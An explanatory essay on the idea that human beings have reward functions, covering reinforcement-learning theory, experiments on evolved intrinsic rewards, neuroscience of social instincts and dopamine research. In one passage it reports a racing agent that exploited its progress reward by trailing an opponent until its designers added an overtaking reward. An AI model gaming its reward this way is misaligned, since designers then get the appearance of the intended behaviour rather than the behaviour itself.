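# Human Reward Functions and the Meaning of Life

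## What does it mean to say that a person has a reward function?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Its reward function is the rule that assigns a number, the reward, to each situation or event. Programmers have used this method to make machines play Go, race simulated cars and balance poles on carts. The field took many of its first ideas from the study of animal learning, and some of its researchers have since applied them to people. They think that a human being also has a reward function, located in the brain, and that asking about the meaning of life means asking what that function rewards.

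Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, put the view in a few sentences near the end of a long interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Wojciech Zaremba*, which came out in August 2021. Fridman, the host, had asked whether there is an objective function that describes the whole of a human life. (An objective function is any quantity that some process works to raise or lower; a reward function is one way of specifying it.) Zaremba answered with a framework he had "these days" for thinking about the question. It contains six claims, and the evidence for one is seldom evidence for another:

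- The meaning of life has to do with reward functions in the brain, such as those for curiosity and human connection.
- These functions mostly stay fixed, though a person can modify them slightly.
- Chance has a part in them: "when you are born, there is some randomness", so that some people care more about building things and others about looking after people.
- People learn some of them later. Zaremba's example was maximising wealth, and he thought such a function might be futile.
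- Pursuing one's reward functions gives satisfaction with life.
- Reward functions are natural objects, much as complex numbers are objects that anyone working out mathematics is likely to run into.

This was a conversation, and the wording is loose. Right after saying "mostly stay fixed", Zaremba added "you can pretty much choose", which is a far stronger claim. The summary that reward functions are "discovered" seems to be Fridman's. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the sentence begins "You're saying", and the reply was only that nature provided some and that people can expand on them. Earlier, Zaremba described meditation as letting a little "reward function" accumulate instead of spreading it over activities. The word there should be "reward", since a function is a rule and can't accumulate.

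He also spoke of reward functions in the plural, where Fridman had asked for one. The two are consistent if a person's total reward is a weighted sum of terms such as food, curiosity and company, with weights that differ from person to person. Engineers often build rewards this way. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) recounts how OpenAI's researchers trained a team of agents for the video game Dota on a sum of several signals from the game, each weighted by how much the designers thought it mattered. But people may not add their rewards together at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes an instinctive value system that never reduces to one dimension, and *Subjective functions* (2025) suggests that the search for a single objective may be misguided, since people make up new objectives as they go.

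### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The standard definitions come from two chapters of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on reinforcement learning, *Introduction* and *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the learner, or agent, is in some state, roughly the information it has about its situation, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The policy alone determines what the agent does, and reward is the basis for changing the policy. If a low reward follows an action, the agent becomes less likely to choose that action in that state again.

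The agent's goal is a large total over time, and later rewards usually count for less. Writing R₁ for the reward that comes at once, R₂ for the one a step later and so on, the quantity to maximise is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a person with a free hour can either rest or practise the piano. Resting gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards. Practising gives nothing now and a reward of 3 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, practising is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the person practises. With a discount factor of 0.3, it is worth only 0.9, so the person rests. The choice changes at a discount factor of one third, while the reward function stays the same. Two people could therefore share a reward function and lead quite different lives, and a friend who thought the difference was that one of them cared more about music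 would be wrong. This complicates Zaremba's remark about builders and carers, because some of the variety he had in mind may come from differences in patience, or in what people have had the chance to learn.

A value function gives, for each state, the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. When the pianist closes the lid after practising, no reward has arrived yet, but that state has a value of 3 because the next step brings a reward of 3. An agent has to estimate these values from experience. One simple method is to average the discounted reward that has followed each state; with enough visits, the average approaches the true value. Good decisions depend on these estimates because, as Sutton and Barto explain, an agent should seek the states of highest value, which may not be the states of highest reward, although without rewards there would be no values to estimate.

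A state's value can be higher or lower than its immediate reward. In one of the textbook's examples, an agent moves at random over a grid of 25 squares and gets a penalty of 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move out of square A gives a reward of 10 but puts the agent where it is likely to hit the edge. Any move out of square B gives a reward of 5 and puts the agent somewhere with better prospects. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of A is 8.8, less than its immediate reward, and the value of B is 5.3, more than its immediate reward. These values also depend on the agent moving at random, and would change if it learned to steer, even though every reward on the grid would stay the same.

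When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weighs each by its probability, which limits the numbers a reward function can contain. Zaremba observed that if people gave their own death a reward of minus infinity, nobody could cross a road. Any action with some chance of death, however small, would have an expected total of minus infinity. Staying in bed also carries some chance of death, so the agent could not rank it above or below crossing the road.

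Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a signal of this kind. They present it as a way of formalising a goal, and they acknowledge that the wider framework may not usefully represent every problem of learning to make decisions. Someone could accept the hypothesis as good engineering but reject the two further claims that Zaremba's answer requires: that human brains actually work by such a signal, and that "purpose" in this sense is what people are asking about when they ask what their lives mean.

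### Inside the animal, outside the learner

People write the reward functions for machines, as Mathewson stresses, and they often have to rewrite them. For Go, the reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything in between. Sony's researchers trained an agent to race in the game Gran Turismo, and first rewarded it for progress around the track. They found that behind a fast enough opponent, the agent would follow and collect its reward safely, so they added a reward for overtaking.

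Nobody writes an animal's reward function, though evolution is usually credited with producing it. The reward signal arises inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system. In the usual textbook diagram, however, an arrow labelled "reward" runs from the environment to the agent. Taken literally, this would mean that a doughnut gives off reward when a person eats it. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) call this picture seriously misleading for animals. They redraw the diagram with the organism split into an agent, which makes decisions and learns, and an internal environment, which includes a "critic" that turns sensations from the outside world into reward.

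The critic counts as part of the environment, even though it sits in the same skull as the learner, because Sutton and Barto place anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside the agent. By that rule, a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs are also part of the environment. The computation of reward has to be outside the agent too, because it defines the task. If the pianist could simply decide that lying on the sofa gives a reward of 3, practice would be pointless, as would learning anything else. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control rather than its knowledge, so someone may understand how sugar comes to be rewarding and still find it just as rewarding.

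Saying that a person has a reward function means that one part of the person scores what happens and another part learns from the scores. The person is both parts together, so a sentence like "you can choose your reward function" is ambiguous. If "you" means the learner and the choice is free, there is no longer a boundary between the two parts, and the learner has no task left. The sentence can still be true in a weaker sense, because the rule excludes only arbitrary change. People do acquire tastes, slowly and indirectly, which is reasonably consistent with "mostly stay fixed".

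Mathewson points out that researchers can score many artificial agents against one standard when the reward belongs to the environment, but lose that comparison when it belongs to the agent. If each person likewise has their own critic, there is no common scale on which one life has collected more reward than another.

### Fitness, reward, learned value and endorsed values

Even after the reward signal has been located, "the function" behind a human life can refer to different things. Fitness is success in leaving descendants. Reward is the signal from the critic. Learned value is an estimate of the reward still to come. Endorsed values are what a person, on reflection, wants to care about. People rarely need to tell these apart, because everyday actions such as eating lunch when hungry are usually good by all four measures.

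Zaremba told Fridman that when you look at a doughnut, you may think that it looks tasty and also that you shouldn't eat it because you want to gain muscle. You may then eat it anyway, he said, "kind of against yourself".

The reward is the best documented part. Michigan Public's *Why there's always room for dessert, according to brain science* (2025) describes a study from the Max Planck Institute for Metabolism Research in which mice that had already eaten were offered sugary feed for half an hour. They took in six times more calories than when the second course was ordinary chow. Nerve cells that normally signal fullness were releasing beta-endorphin, one of the body's own opioids. According to the Max Planck Society's *Dessert stomach emerges in the brain*, this happened from the first drops in the mouth, even in mice that had never eaten sugar. That is good evidence of a primary reward,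 meaning one that needs no earlier learning. The same brain region responded in scans of human volunteers who received sugar solution through a tube, but this is weaker evidence of a primary reward because any adult volunteer has eaten sugar for years. In the theory, reward is a single number, and the opioid release is at most one component of it.

Evolutionary fitness could explain the reward, but the two no longer match. Henning Fenselau, who led the study, notes that sugar is rare in nature and gives quick energy, so it makes evolutionary sense for the brain to take it whenever it is available. *Endogenous opioids in the nucleus accumbens promote approach to high-fat food* says that a preference for sweet and fatty food may once have been adaptive, but now very likely contributes to obesity and diabetes. Pudding still tastes good to a well-fed diner, even though eating it does not increase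 the number of their descendants.

Learned value includes the rewards that come later. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a second helping gives a reward of 2 now and a reward of −3 two steps later, from a bad night's sleep. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is 2 − 0.81 × 3 = −0.43, and an experienced diner declines it. With a discount factor of 0.5, its value is 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 1.25, and the same diner, now less patient, accepts it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has a similar example, in which the choice between two dishes on a menu depends on how each will affect future health. Concluding from such a choice that the diner finds salad more rewarding than cake would confuse value with reward.

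The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx objects to the same confusion in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu, but an observer who treats her choices as a direct display of her reward function concludes that being vaccinated is itself rewarding. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to everything else she cares about. Suppose flu is worth −20 to her and staying well 0, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. Her expected loss falls from 6 to 2, a gain of 4. Subtracting 1 for a sore arm gives vaccination a value of 3, even though the only reward in the act itself is negative. If she were already immune, she would gain nothing from the vaccine and its value would be −1.

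Zaremba's example of a learned reward function, maximising wealth, may belong here too. Money predicts food, safety and other people's regard, and Singh and colleagues describe how predictors of primary rewards come to act as rewards themselves. On that account, someone who maximises wealth may have the same critic as anyone else, and has learned a value function rather than a reward function.

Endorsed values are harder to explain in terms of reward. The wish to gain muscle could be a wish for a reward, and people may choose the doughnut instead because that reward comes later. But people also turn down dessert because they are fasting or have made a promise, and some who enjoy dessert wish they enjoyed sugar less, which is a wish about the reward function itself. A defender of the reward view can answer that guilt and pride are also rewards and should be included in the total, and perhaps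 they should. But a person who chooses the doughnut even with the guilt included may still think, a year later, that it was the wrong choice. Either this judgement is a better estimate of total reward than the one they acted on, in which case it is a learned value, or it is about something other than total reward.

Zaremba needed a standard of this sort himself, because calling the pursuit of wealth futile means faulting a reward function for something other than the number it produces. He used satisfaction as the standard, saying that some reward functions leave a person not quite satisfied even when they optimise them. But a little earlier in the same answer, he had described satisfaction as the result of optimising reward functions.

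## Where would human rewards have come from?

Zaremba told Fridman that nature had provided some reward functions, such as curiosity and human connection. Neither directly provides food or produces children. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, so it isn't obvious why humans would have evolved to find them rewarding.

The most direct design would be a reward of 1 at the birth of each child and 0 for everything else. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 sequel to *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues give this as an example of a reward that translates fitness directly into a signal. People would learn poorly from it, because they would get no reward in childhood, not even for eating, and could starve long before having their first child.

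### The best reward function for a given learner

In their 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues turned the question of where rewards come from into an optimisation problem. Take a learner with a particular way of learning. Let R be the set of reward functions it could have, and P a probability distribution over the environments it might be born into. Place the learner in an environment drawn from P, let it live out its life while learning from a reward function r, and call the full record of that life h. A fitness function F gives the life a score, F(h). The optimal reward function is

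r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R

where E[F(h)] is the average fitness over many such lives, and "arg max" picks out the r for which that average is highest. Only F decides which reward function wins, however much or little reward the learner collects along the way.

Which reward function wins depends on P. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one reward function leads to ten descendants in wet country and none in dry, while another leads to six in both. If half of all births happen in each, the averages are 5 and 6, and the second function wins. If 80 per cent happen in wet country, the averages are 8 and 6, and the first wins.

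Singh and colleagues expected this to produce two kinds of adaptation. The optimal reward function would capture what is true across environments, such as the fact that water matters. The value function, which each learner builds in its lifetime, would capture what is true of a particular environment, such as where the water is.

### A reward for drinking in a world that counts only meals

They tested the idea in a simulated world of 6 by 6 squares, which walls divided into four rooms connected by gaps. Each life lasted 75,000 time steps, with food in one corner and water in another, both chosen at random at the start and fixed until the end. The agent could move, eat or drink. Eating took away its hunger for one time step, and every step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10 per cent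 chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

A reward function in this world assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 of them, and the best was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Fitness depended only on whether the agent was fed, but the best reward function also depended on thirst. A hungry agent lost an extra 0.04 at each step when it was also thirsty. Every function that beat the best "fitness-based" one (a function with one number for fed and another for hungry) included such a penalty, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agents drank far more and ate too little. The bottom row looks odd because being fed and thirsty earns twice as much as being fed and not thirsty, but the agent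 was fed so rarely that Singh and colleagues left those cases out when they calculated the penalty.

An agent rewarded only for food could in principle learn that water is valuable, because drinking makes the next meal possible. But the drink comes many steps before the meal, so the agent has to work its value estimates back through all of those steps. With the thirst penalty, it learns on the next step that drinking was a good idea.

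The minus signs also encourage the agent to explore. Its value estimates start close to zero, so when ordinary life scores slightly below zero, anything it hasn't tried looks better than what it has. Adding the same constant to every reward could remove this effect without changing which behaviour is best. Singh and colleagues think the lack of this effect is probably why the simplest fitness-based functions, which gave hunger a reward of exactly 0, did very badly.

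By definition, the best candidate had to do at least as well as the fitness-based functions, because they were among the candidates. But the definition did not guarantee the rest of the result, which was that many candidates did better and that all of these penalised something with no fitness value of its own.

### Why curiosity might pay

The second experiment used the same grid, with two boxes in the corners instead of food and water. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, during which the agent could eat, and then opened fully and the food escaped. Each open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at every step. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so it could not raise its fitness during the first half of its life.

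Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best for this version gave 0.5 for being fed with both boxes open and 0.3 for being fed with one open. Being hungry gave −0.05 per step, or −0.01 if a box was half-open. A hungry agent with no food available therefore did best by opening boxes, so it learned to find and open them early in life, before any food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based function began to learn that opening boxes leads to food only after the food appeared. They also learned to wait beside one box for it to close, whereas the others ran back and forth between the two. Running was the better policy because a box took ten steps on average to close and the walk to the other one was usually shorter.

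An observer who didn't know about the food would probably say that the young agent was playing. Long before these simulations, psychologists had evidence from animals that exploration is rewarding in itself. Singh and colleagues review findings that rats crossed electrified grids to explore new spaces and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much opportunity to learn that exploring leads to food. A learned reward also loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas exploration stays rewarding. These observations are better evidence than any grid world that curiosity is a primary reward in people. The simulation adds a reason why selection would have favoured it.

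In another experiment from 2010, the agent was a bird hunting for a worm at the ends of three dead-end corridors. The bird could see the worm only when they were on the same square, and after each meal a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its route with a model of the world that it learned as it went, but the model kept no record of where the bird had already looked. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with about 60 for a bird that moved at random. The learning bird got stuck because its model predicted worms where it had found them before.

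The best reward function added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c was the number of steps since the bird had last done the same thing in the same place. Repeating an action immediately got no bonus, and repeating it after ten steps got 0.9. The best weights were 0.989 for this bonus and 0.147 for eating, so novelty counted almost seven times as much as food. With these weights, the bird ate about 409 worms, nearly four hundred times as many as with the reward function used for comparison.

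A reinforcement learning (RL) agent can tire of one reward and pursue another even if its reward function never changes, because that function can take its recent history or bodily state as input. The bird and the agent in the first experiment are both ordinary RL agents of this kind. The bird loses interest in whatever it has just done, and the other agent alternates between food and water. In November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human beings are "semi-RL agents". He said people pursue a reward until their emotions make them tire of it, and then pursue a different one. But tiring of a reward doesn't show that people are only partly RL agents. People do differ from the powerful machine he was contrasting them with, which pursues one aim single-mindedly.

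### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) explained in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* why a reward that differs from fitness can lead to more fitness. They argued that engineers, who usually give a machine their own goal as its reward, are often wrong to do so when the machine has limited abilities.

In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a set number of steps ahead, from zero to nine. The worm was never more than eight steps of planning away. A bird that could not plan moved at random, and no reward function could help it. A bird that planned eight steps ahead did as well as possible with a reward only for worms. Between these extremes, the novelty bonus helped, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have.

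Another of their worlds had a dark room in which the agent could not tell two squares apart. When rewarded only for food, the agent kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. Sorg and colleagues then tried reward functions that could penalise places where the agent's predictions kept failing. With the best of these, the agent took the longer route around the room, as if it were afraid of the dark, and found 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138. The best agent that avoided the room found 0.0903.

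Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, similarly concluded that someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants if that were their only goal. Real people understand far less, so evolution favors those who want food and sex.

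Evolution's criterion is therefore not the creature's aim. The agent in the first experiment drinks because its reward is lower when it is thirsty, and nothing in it represents fitness. Sex is more closely connected with reproduction than childhood play is, but Singh and colleagues regard both as only predictors of evolutionary success. Saying that the purpose of a human life is to spread its genes substitutes fitness, F, for reward, r. A couple who use contraception all their lives may do very well on r even though they score zero on F, at least through children of their own.

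The definition also guarantees nothing about environments outside P. Sutskever gave the example of hunger, which he thinks guides people badly now that food is abundant. But he thought emotions mostly still work well in the modern world because they are simple, and simple things are useful in a very wide range of situations. He told Patel he had read about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear. Sutskever inferred that emotions built in by evolution shape people's value functions. One case recalled from memory is weak evidence for that, although it fits the idea that a limited learner needs help from its rewards.

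### How much of this is evolution?

Singh and colleagues tried out reward functions from a list and kept the best, rather than simulating evolution. Niekum's *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) came closer to simulating it, using genetic programming to breed reward functions for the hungry and thirsty agent over many generations. The evolved function did better than the winner of the original search, partly because it could use any number instead of a few preset ones. When Niekum added meaningless variables to the input, evolution slowed down only a little. Ackley and Littman had already used evolutionary methods to search for reward functions in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Singh and colleagues cite that work as a forerunner, but say that it evolved learned rewards directly and had no general theory.

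In all of this work, the experimenters decided what would count as fitness, which nobody does in nature. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object more generally to treating evolution as maximising anything. Organisms have to be good enough to survive and reproduce, and many do so by finding a new way of life instead of beating their rivals at an old one. Grass and grasshoppers both persist, and there is no scale on which one is the better solution. This is a fair criticism of the word "optimal", but Singh and colleagues note that their argument requires only that some reward functions give an advantage over others.

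Hamidi and Deacon also argue that researchers can't fully formalise goals without also formalising how evolution produces them and, in the end, the physical conditions that allow evolution to happen. Engineers supply the rewards for machines. For animals, some theories derive reward from the body's need to keep quantities such as temperature within safe limits, but these theories rely on evolution to explain the limits. Hamidi and Deacon are right that explaining why people have these goals and not others requires an account of their origin, but the goals can be described without one, just as someone can measure the temperature at which a thermostat switches on without knowing who set it.

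"Human Reward Functions and the Meaning of Life" also raises the more speculative possibility that selection could produce new reward functions within a single lifetime. This could happen if patterns of brain activity copy themselves, vary and compete, much as organisms do. Some neuroscientists have proposed that they do, but the proposed mechanisms are still hypothetical.

### The trouble with wanting to be liked

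Rewards were also much easier to define in the simulations than in nature, because the experimenters gave each reward function its inputs. "Thirsty" was a variable with a known place in the program. The body has something similar for thirst, but not for human connection.

Sutskever told Patel that it is "really mysterious how evolution encodes high-level desires". He could see how genes might make people like the smell of food, because a smell is a chemical and genes can connect the cells that detect it to dopamine neurons. But no cell detects that other people think well of you. The brain has to work that out from many pieces of information, using concepts that a newborn doesn't have. Yet Sutskever felt strongly that people are born to care about their social standing, because even those with severe mental and emotional problems tend to care about it. He also thought these desires had evolved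 recently and quickly, which makes them harder to explain.

He had considered and rejected one solution, that genes could attach reward to activity at a fixed location in the brain. This seemed possible because neurons mostly connect to their neighbours, so each kind of processing tends to occupy its own region, in about the same place in everyone. But some children lose half of their brain to surgery and still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. Patel added that in people born blind, other senses take over the visual area, and he doubted that such people stop wanting to be liked.

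Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had made a general argument of this kind three years earlier in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). The argument begins with a machine that learns about the world and forms a concept of a tree. Its programmers cannot write code in advance that counts the trees the machine believes exist, because they don't know where in the network the concept will be or what form it will take. The genome faces the same problem with a brain that hasn't learned anything yet. Turner infers that it cannot contain instructions for a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death, family, or someone of higher status. It can only specify circuits whose inputs come from a known location, such as a detector for cute faces connected to the cells of the retina.

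Turner also argued from blindness, and his argument is tighter than Patel's. If a circuit made people care about others by checking the place where sighted people keep their concept of a person, it would fail in people blind from birth, because their concept would be somewhere else. Blind people still care about others, so this circuit cannot be the explanation. Turner put the chance that evolution had found some other workaround at less than 4 per cent, later raised it to about 8 and then lowered it to 3.

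The genome can't inspect a finished spine either, but it can still specify one because a spine grows in much the same place whatever its owner experiences. Where a concept forms depends on experience, so Turner's argument still holds for concepts.

The replies under Turner's essay are harder to dismiss. One commenter pointed out that organisms were finding food and avoiding danger long before they had anything like a cortex, so evolution already had circuits for those goals and could connect the newer learning machinery to them through signals from inside the body. This makes hunger and sex easier to explain, but how it would help explain status is less clear. Another commenter proposed that a crude innate circuit stands in for the concept at first and trains its own replacement. Imprinting seems to work this way. A duckling's genes need not contain a concept of its mother, only a tendency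 to follow the first large moving thing it meets, which is normally its mother. If it meets a person first, it follows the person.

### Byrnes's answer

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed an idea of this second kind in much more detail. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out with no knowledge, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits come from the genes. The steering subsystem produces primary rewards, but it has no access to the meaning of activity in the cortex, where one pattern among a vast number represents being insulted.

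His simplest example is fear of spiders. The brainstem contains a crude detector for small skittering things, which also responds to centipedes and misses spiders that sit still. When it fires, the heart beats faster and attention shifts to the spider, so activity in the cortex now represents spiders. Another group of cells, perhaps in the amygdala, receives this activity as input and learns to predict the brainstem's reaction. An error signal after each prediction improves later ones. Soon the word "spider" or a glance at a certain corner of the basement leads these cells to predict alarm, and the prediction can itself set off the reaction.

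The genes never had to specify where the concept of a spider would be, because the predictor found it by learning and would have found it wherever it was. This is the proposal's answer to Turner's argument. The jump of attention matters because the predictor learns from whatever the cortex is doing at the time. If a spider turned up while someone was daydreaming about Taylor Swift and the daydream continued, they would learn to be alarmed by Taylor Swift.

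A reward for being liked takes more steps to produce. Byrnes proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a single signal, which means roughly "I am thinking of another person". Predictors learn to switch on the same signal at the thought of someone who isn't there, as they do with spiders. The signal also turns attention away from one's own body for a fraction of a second. The predictors for pleasure and distress have learned from the person's own feelings, but at that moment the cortex represents only the feelings it associates with the other person. If the predictor for pleasure fires while the signal is on, the steering subsystem can treat this as "the other person is pleased". It then produces a reward if the other person counts as a friend and a penalty if they count as an enemy, and both are larger when the encounter seems important.

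Byrnes argues that the same mechanism that produces compassion and spite also produces a desire for approval, without any extra parts. Eye contact is one of its strongest triggers, and someone making eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. The pleasure you detect in them at such moments is therefore mostly pleasure about you, and you learn to seek it. The same circuit could lead to different personalities. A person who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly reacts to people in the background would come to care mainly about approval, while someone who notices everyone and finds eye contact overwhelming would come to care more about how others feel.

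This shows how circuits with no concept of standing could produce a preference for good standing, an explanation Sutskever said he couldn't find, but brains may not work this way. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls the two subsystems (the innate detectors and the predictors) "rock-solid in my mind", but describes the social circuits as much more speculative and oversimplified at best. He doesn't know which cells carry the signal for thinking of another person, and suggests tracing the outputs of the brainstem's face detector to find them. He cites experiments in which rats free other rats from restraints, but only those they feel friendly towards, and concedes that a simpler rule, such as a reward for hearing a happy squeak, could explain this. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his work a remarkable synthesis, but its author had proposed a related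 theory in 2016 and was likely to be sympathetic.

In most artificial agents, learning generalises only after the reward arrives, in the value function. Another essay by Byrnes, *Reward Function Design*, explains why in people the learned predictors also have to feed into the reward itself. Someone who sees a large spider and shuts their eyes is still near it, but the brainstem's detector no longer responds. If the penalty stopped too, they would soon learn to deal with spiders by shutting their eyes. With input from the predictors, the penalty can continue while the spider is out of sight. The same arrangement explains why people can get a reward just by thinking, for example when they realise that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment. If Byrnes is right, genes supply the triggers and wiring of a person's reward function, but which events an adult finds rewarding depends partly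 on what the predictors have learned.

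## Is the human reward function fixed, or is it learned?

Zaremba said both that people's reward functions mostly stay fixed and that people learn some of them later. Both can be true, because experience can set something that then hardly changes. For example, a young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song in roughly its first five weeks, practises it for about two months, and then keeps much the same song as an adult. Innate rewards can also change. Nobody has to learn to enjoy an addictive drug, but Rigoli (2026) notes in *On the origin of the reward function* that repeated use changes how much the user values it.

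Researchers disagree about how much of a reward function can come from experience. On one view, genes determine what is rewarding, and people learn only to predict it. On another, people can learn a new standard of reward from experience, as the finch does from its tutor. The psychologist Samuel Gershman has proposed that people choose their own rewards by choosing goals.

### Innate rewards and learned predictions

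A learner whose rewards never change can still change a great deal, because it keeps correcting its predictions. After each step, it compares what it expected with what happened. The difference is the prediction error:

δ = R + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where R is the reward that has just arrived, V is the learner's estimate of a state's value and γ is the discount factor. If δ is positive, things went better than expected and the learner raises its estimate for the state it has just left. If δ is negative, it lowers the estimate. The pianist who has closed the lid and expects a reward of 3 has a prediction error of 0 if the reward comes and −3 if it doesn't.

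Suppose a tone always comes just before some juice with a reward of 1, and an animal corrects its estimate of the tone's value by half of the error each time. The estimate goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The error when the juice arrives shrinks from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, even though the juice's reward is still 1. The tone, which comes without warning, starts to produce a positive error because the animal now expects juice when it hears it.

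Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like δ. They fire more when an unexpected reward or a cue that predicts a reward appears, and less when an expected reward fails to come, according to the summary in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy et al., 2025). A burst of dopamine is therefore poor evidence that something is a primary reward. A fully expected doughnut might produce no burst, while an unexpected whiff of the bakery might produce a large one.

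Prediction errors can't account for everything dopamine does, because dopamine also rises and falls with movement. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued from experiments on mice that dopamine doesn't signal these errors at all. They think it helps an animal look back from a reward to find what caused it. If they are right, the formula above describes the wrong learning process, but animals could still be born with all of their primary rewards.

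Steven Byrnes bases a model of everyday motivation on the view that primary rewards are innate. In the introduction to his essay series on valence, he proposes that the brain gives each thought a single number, its valence. If the thought "I could open the window right now" has a positive valence, it persists and the person probably gets up to open it. If its valence is negative, the brain discards it and moves to another thought. Valence is different from pleasure. Someone who climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater may dislike the climb, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" has a positive valence all the way up.

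Byrnes argues in a later essay of the series, *Valence & Normativity*, that all valence ultimately comes from innate drives, such as the drives to eat when hungry, to avoid pain and to be liked. A drive can set the valence of a thought directly, as when a hungry person starts eating. When no drive overrides it, the brain's estimate, based on what has usually followed the thought, becomes the valence. If opening Twitter often leads to a notification that someone liked a post, the idea of opening Twitter takes on some of the notification's valence. Valence therefore works like a reward at some moments and like a learned value at others.

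On this account, drives are innate but goals are not. Getting out of debt is a goal, for example, and nobody is born with a concept of debt. Byrnes also argues that reasoning needs some motivation to start from. If someone tells you that your trousers should have an even number of belt loops, and can add only that otherwise the number would be odd, you have no reason to care. If they tell you that a principle would bring justice to the oppressed, you may well care, because that idea already appeals to you. The example is convincing about the need for an existing motivation, but it doesn't show that the motivation has to be innate, since it could have been acquired in childhood.

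Experimenters have tested in rats whether a learned reward can become independent of the primary reward behind it. In a 2005 study by Parkinson and colleagues, which Rigoli reviews, rats saw a visual signal before they received sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats sick, so that they would no longer want it. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the signal. In an older experiment, animals learned that one signal meant food, and then that a tone meant the signal. After the experimenters devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the signal but kept responding to the tone, which had never come with food.

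Rigoli concludes that things people or animals have learned to value can enter the reward function. Someone could object that the rats just had an out-of-date estimate of the signal's value. Rigoli finds this too strict, because if the reward function excludes everything learned by definition, we can't ask whether it is learned. That is reasonable, but learned rewards fade once the primary reward stops following them, as we would expect if the animals were slowly correcting an estimate.

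### A song as a standard of reward

A young finch learns to sing without being given food for singing well. It practises alone, listens to itself and improves. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) compare this with practising the piano, where A-sharp is neither good nor bad in itself and is a mistake only if the player meant to strike another note.

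They recorded from 125 neurons in the midbrains of 26 adult finches. As each bird sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over one syllable, in an average of 44 per cent of songs, chosen at random. This made it seem to the bird that it had sung the syllable badly. Seventeen of the neurons responded, including 13 of the 14 that the researchers had traced to the part of the brain that birds need for learning songs. After a distorted syllable, these neurons' firing fell by an average of 75 per cent. When the syllable came through undistorted, their firing rose by an average of 77 per cent, just after the distortion would have come.

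The distortion affected these neurons only when it resulted from the bird's own singing. When Gadagkar and colleagues played the birds recordings of their own songs while they weren't singing, the same neurons responded equally to the distorted and undistorted versions, which suggests that the neurons' response during singing didn't simply reflect a dislike of the noise.

In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, a bird should expect 0.5 from the first and 0.8 from the second, so a clean version is better than expected by 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. After clean versions, dopamine neurons' firing rose by 67 and 22 per cent, which fits well. Distortion lowered firing by about the same amount for both syllables, 59 and 63 per cent, although the same reasoning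 predicts a bigger fall for the second. Dopamine neurons show a similar weakness with ordinary rewards, perhaps because a neuron that has almost stopped firing can't go much lower. The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) explains that the birds therefore compare each attempt with both the song they are aiming for and how well they have been singing it lately.

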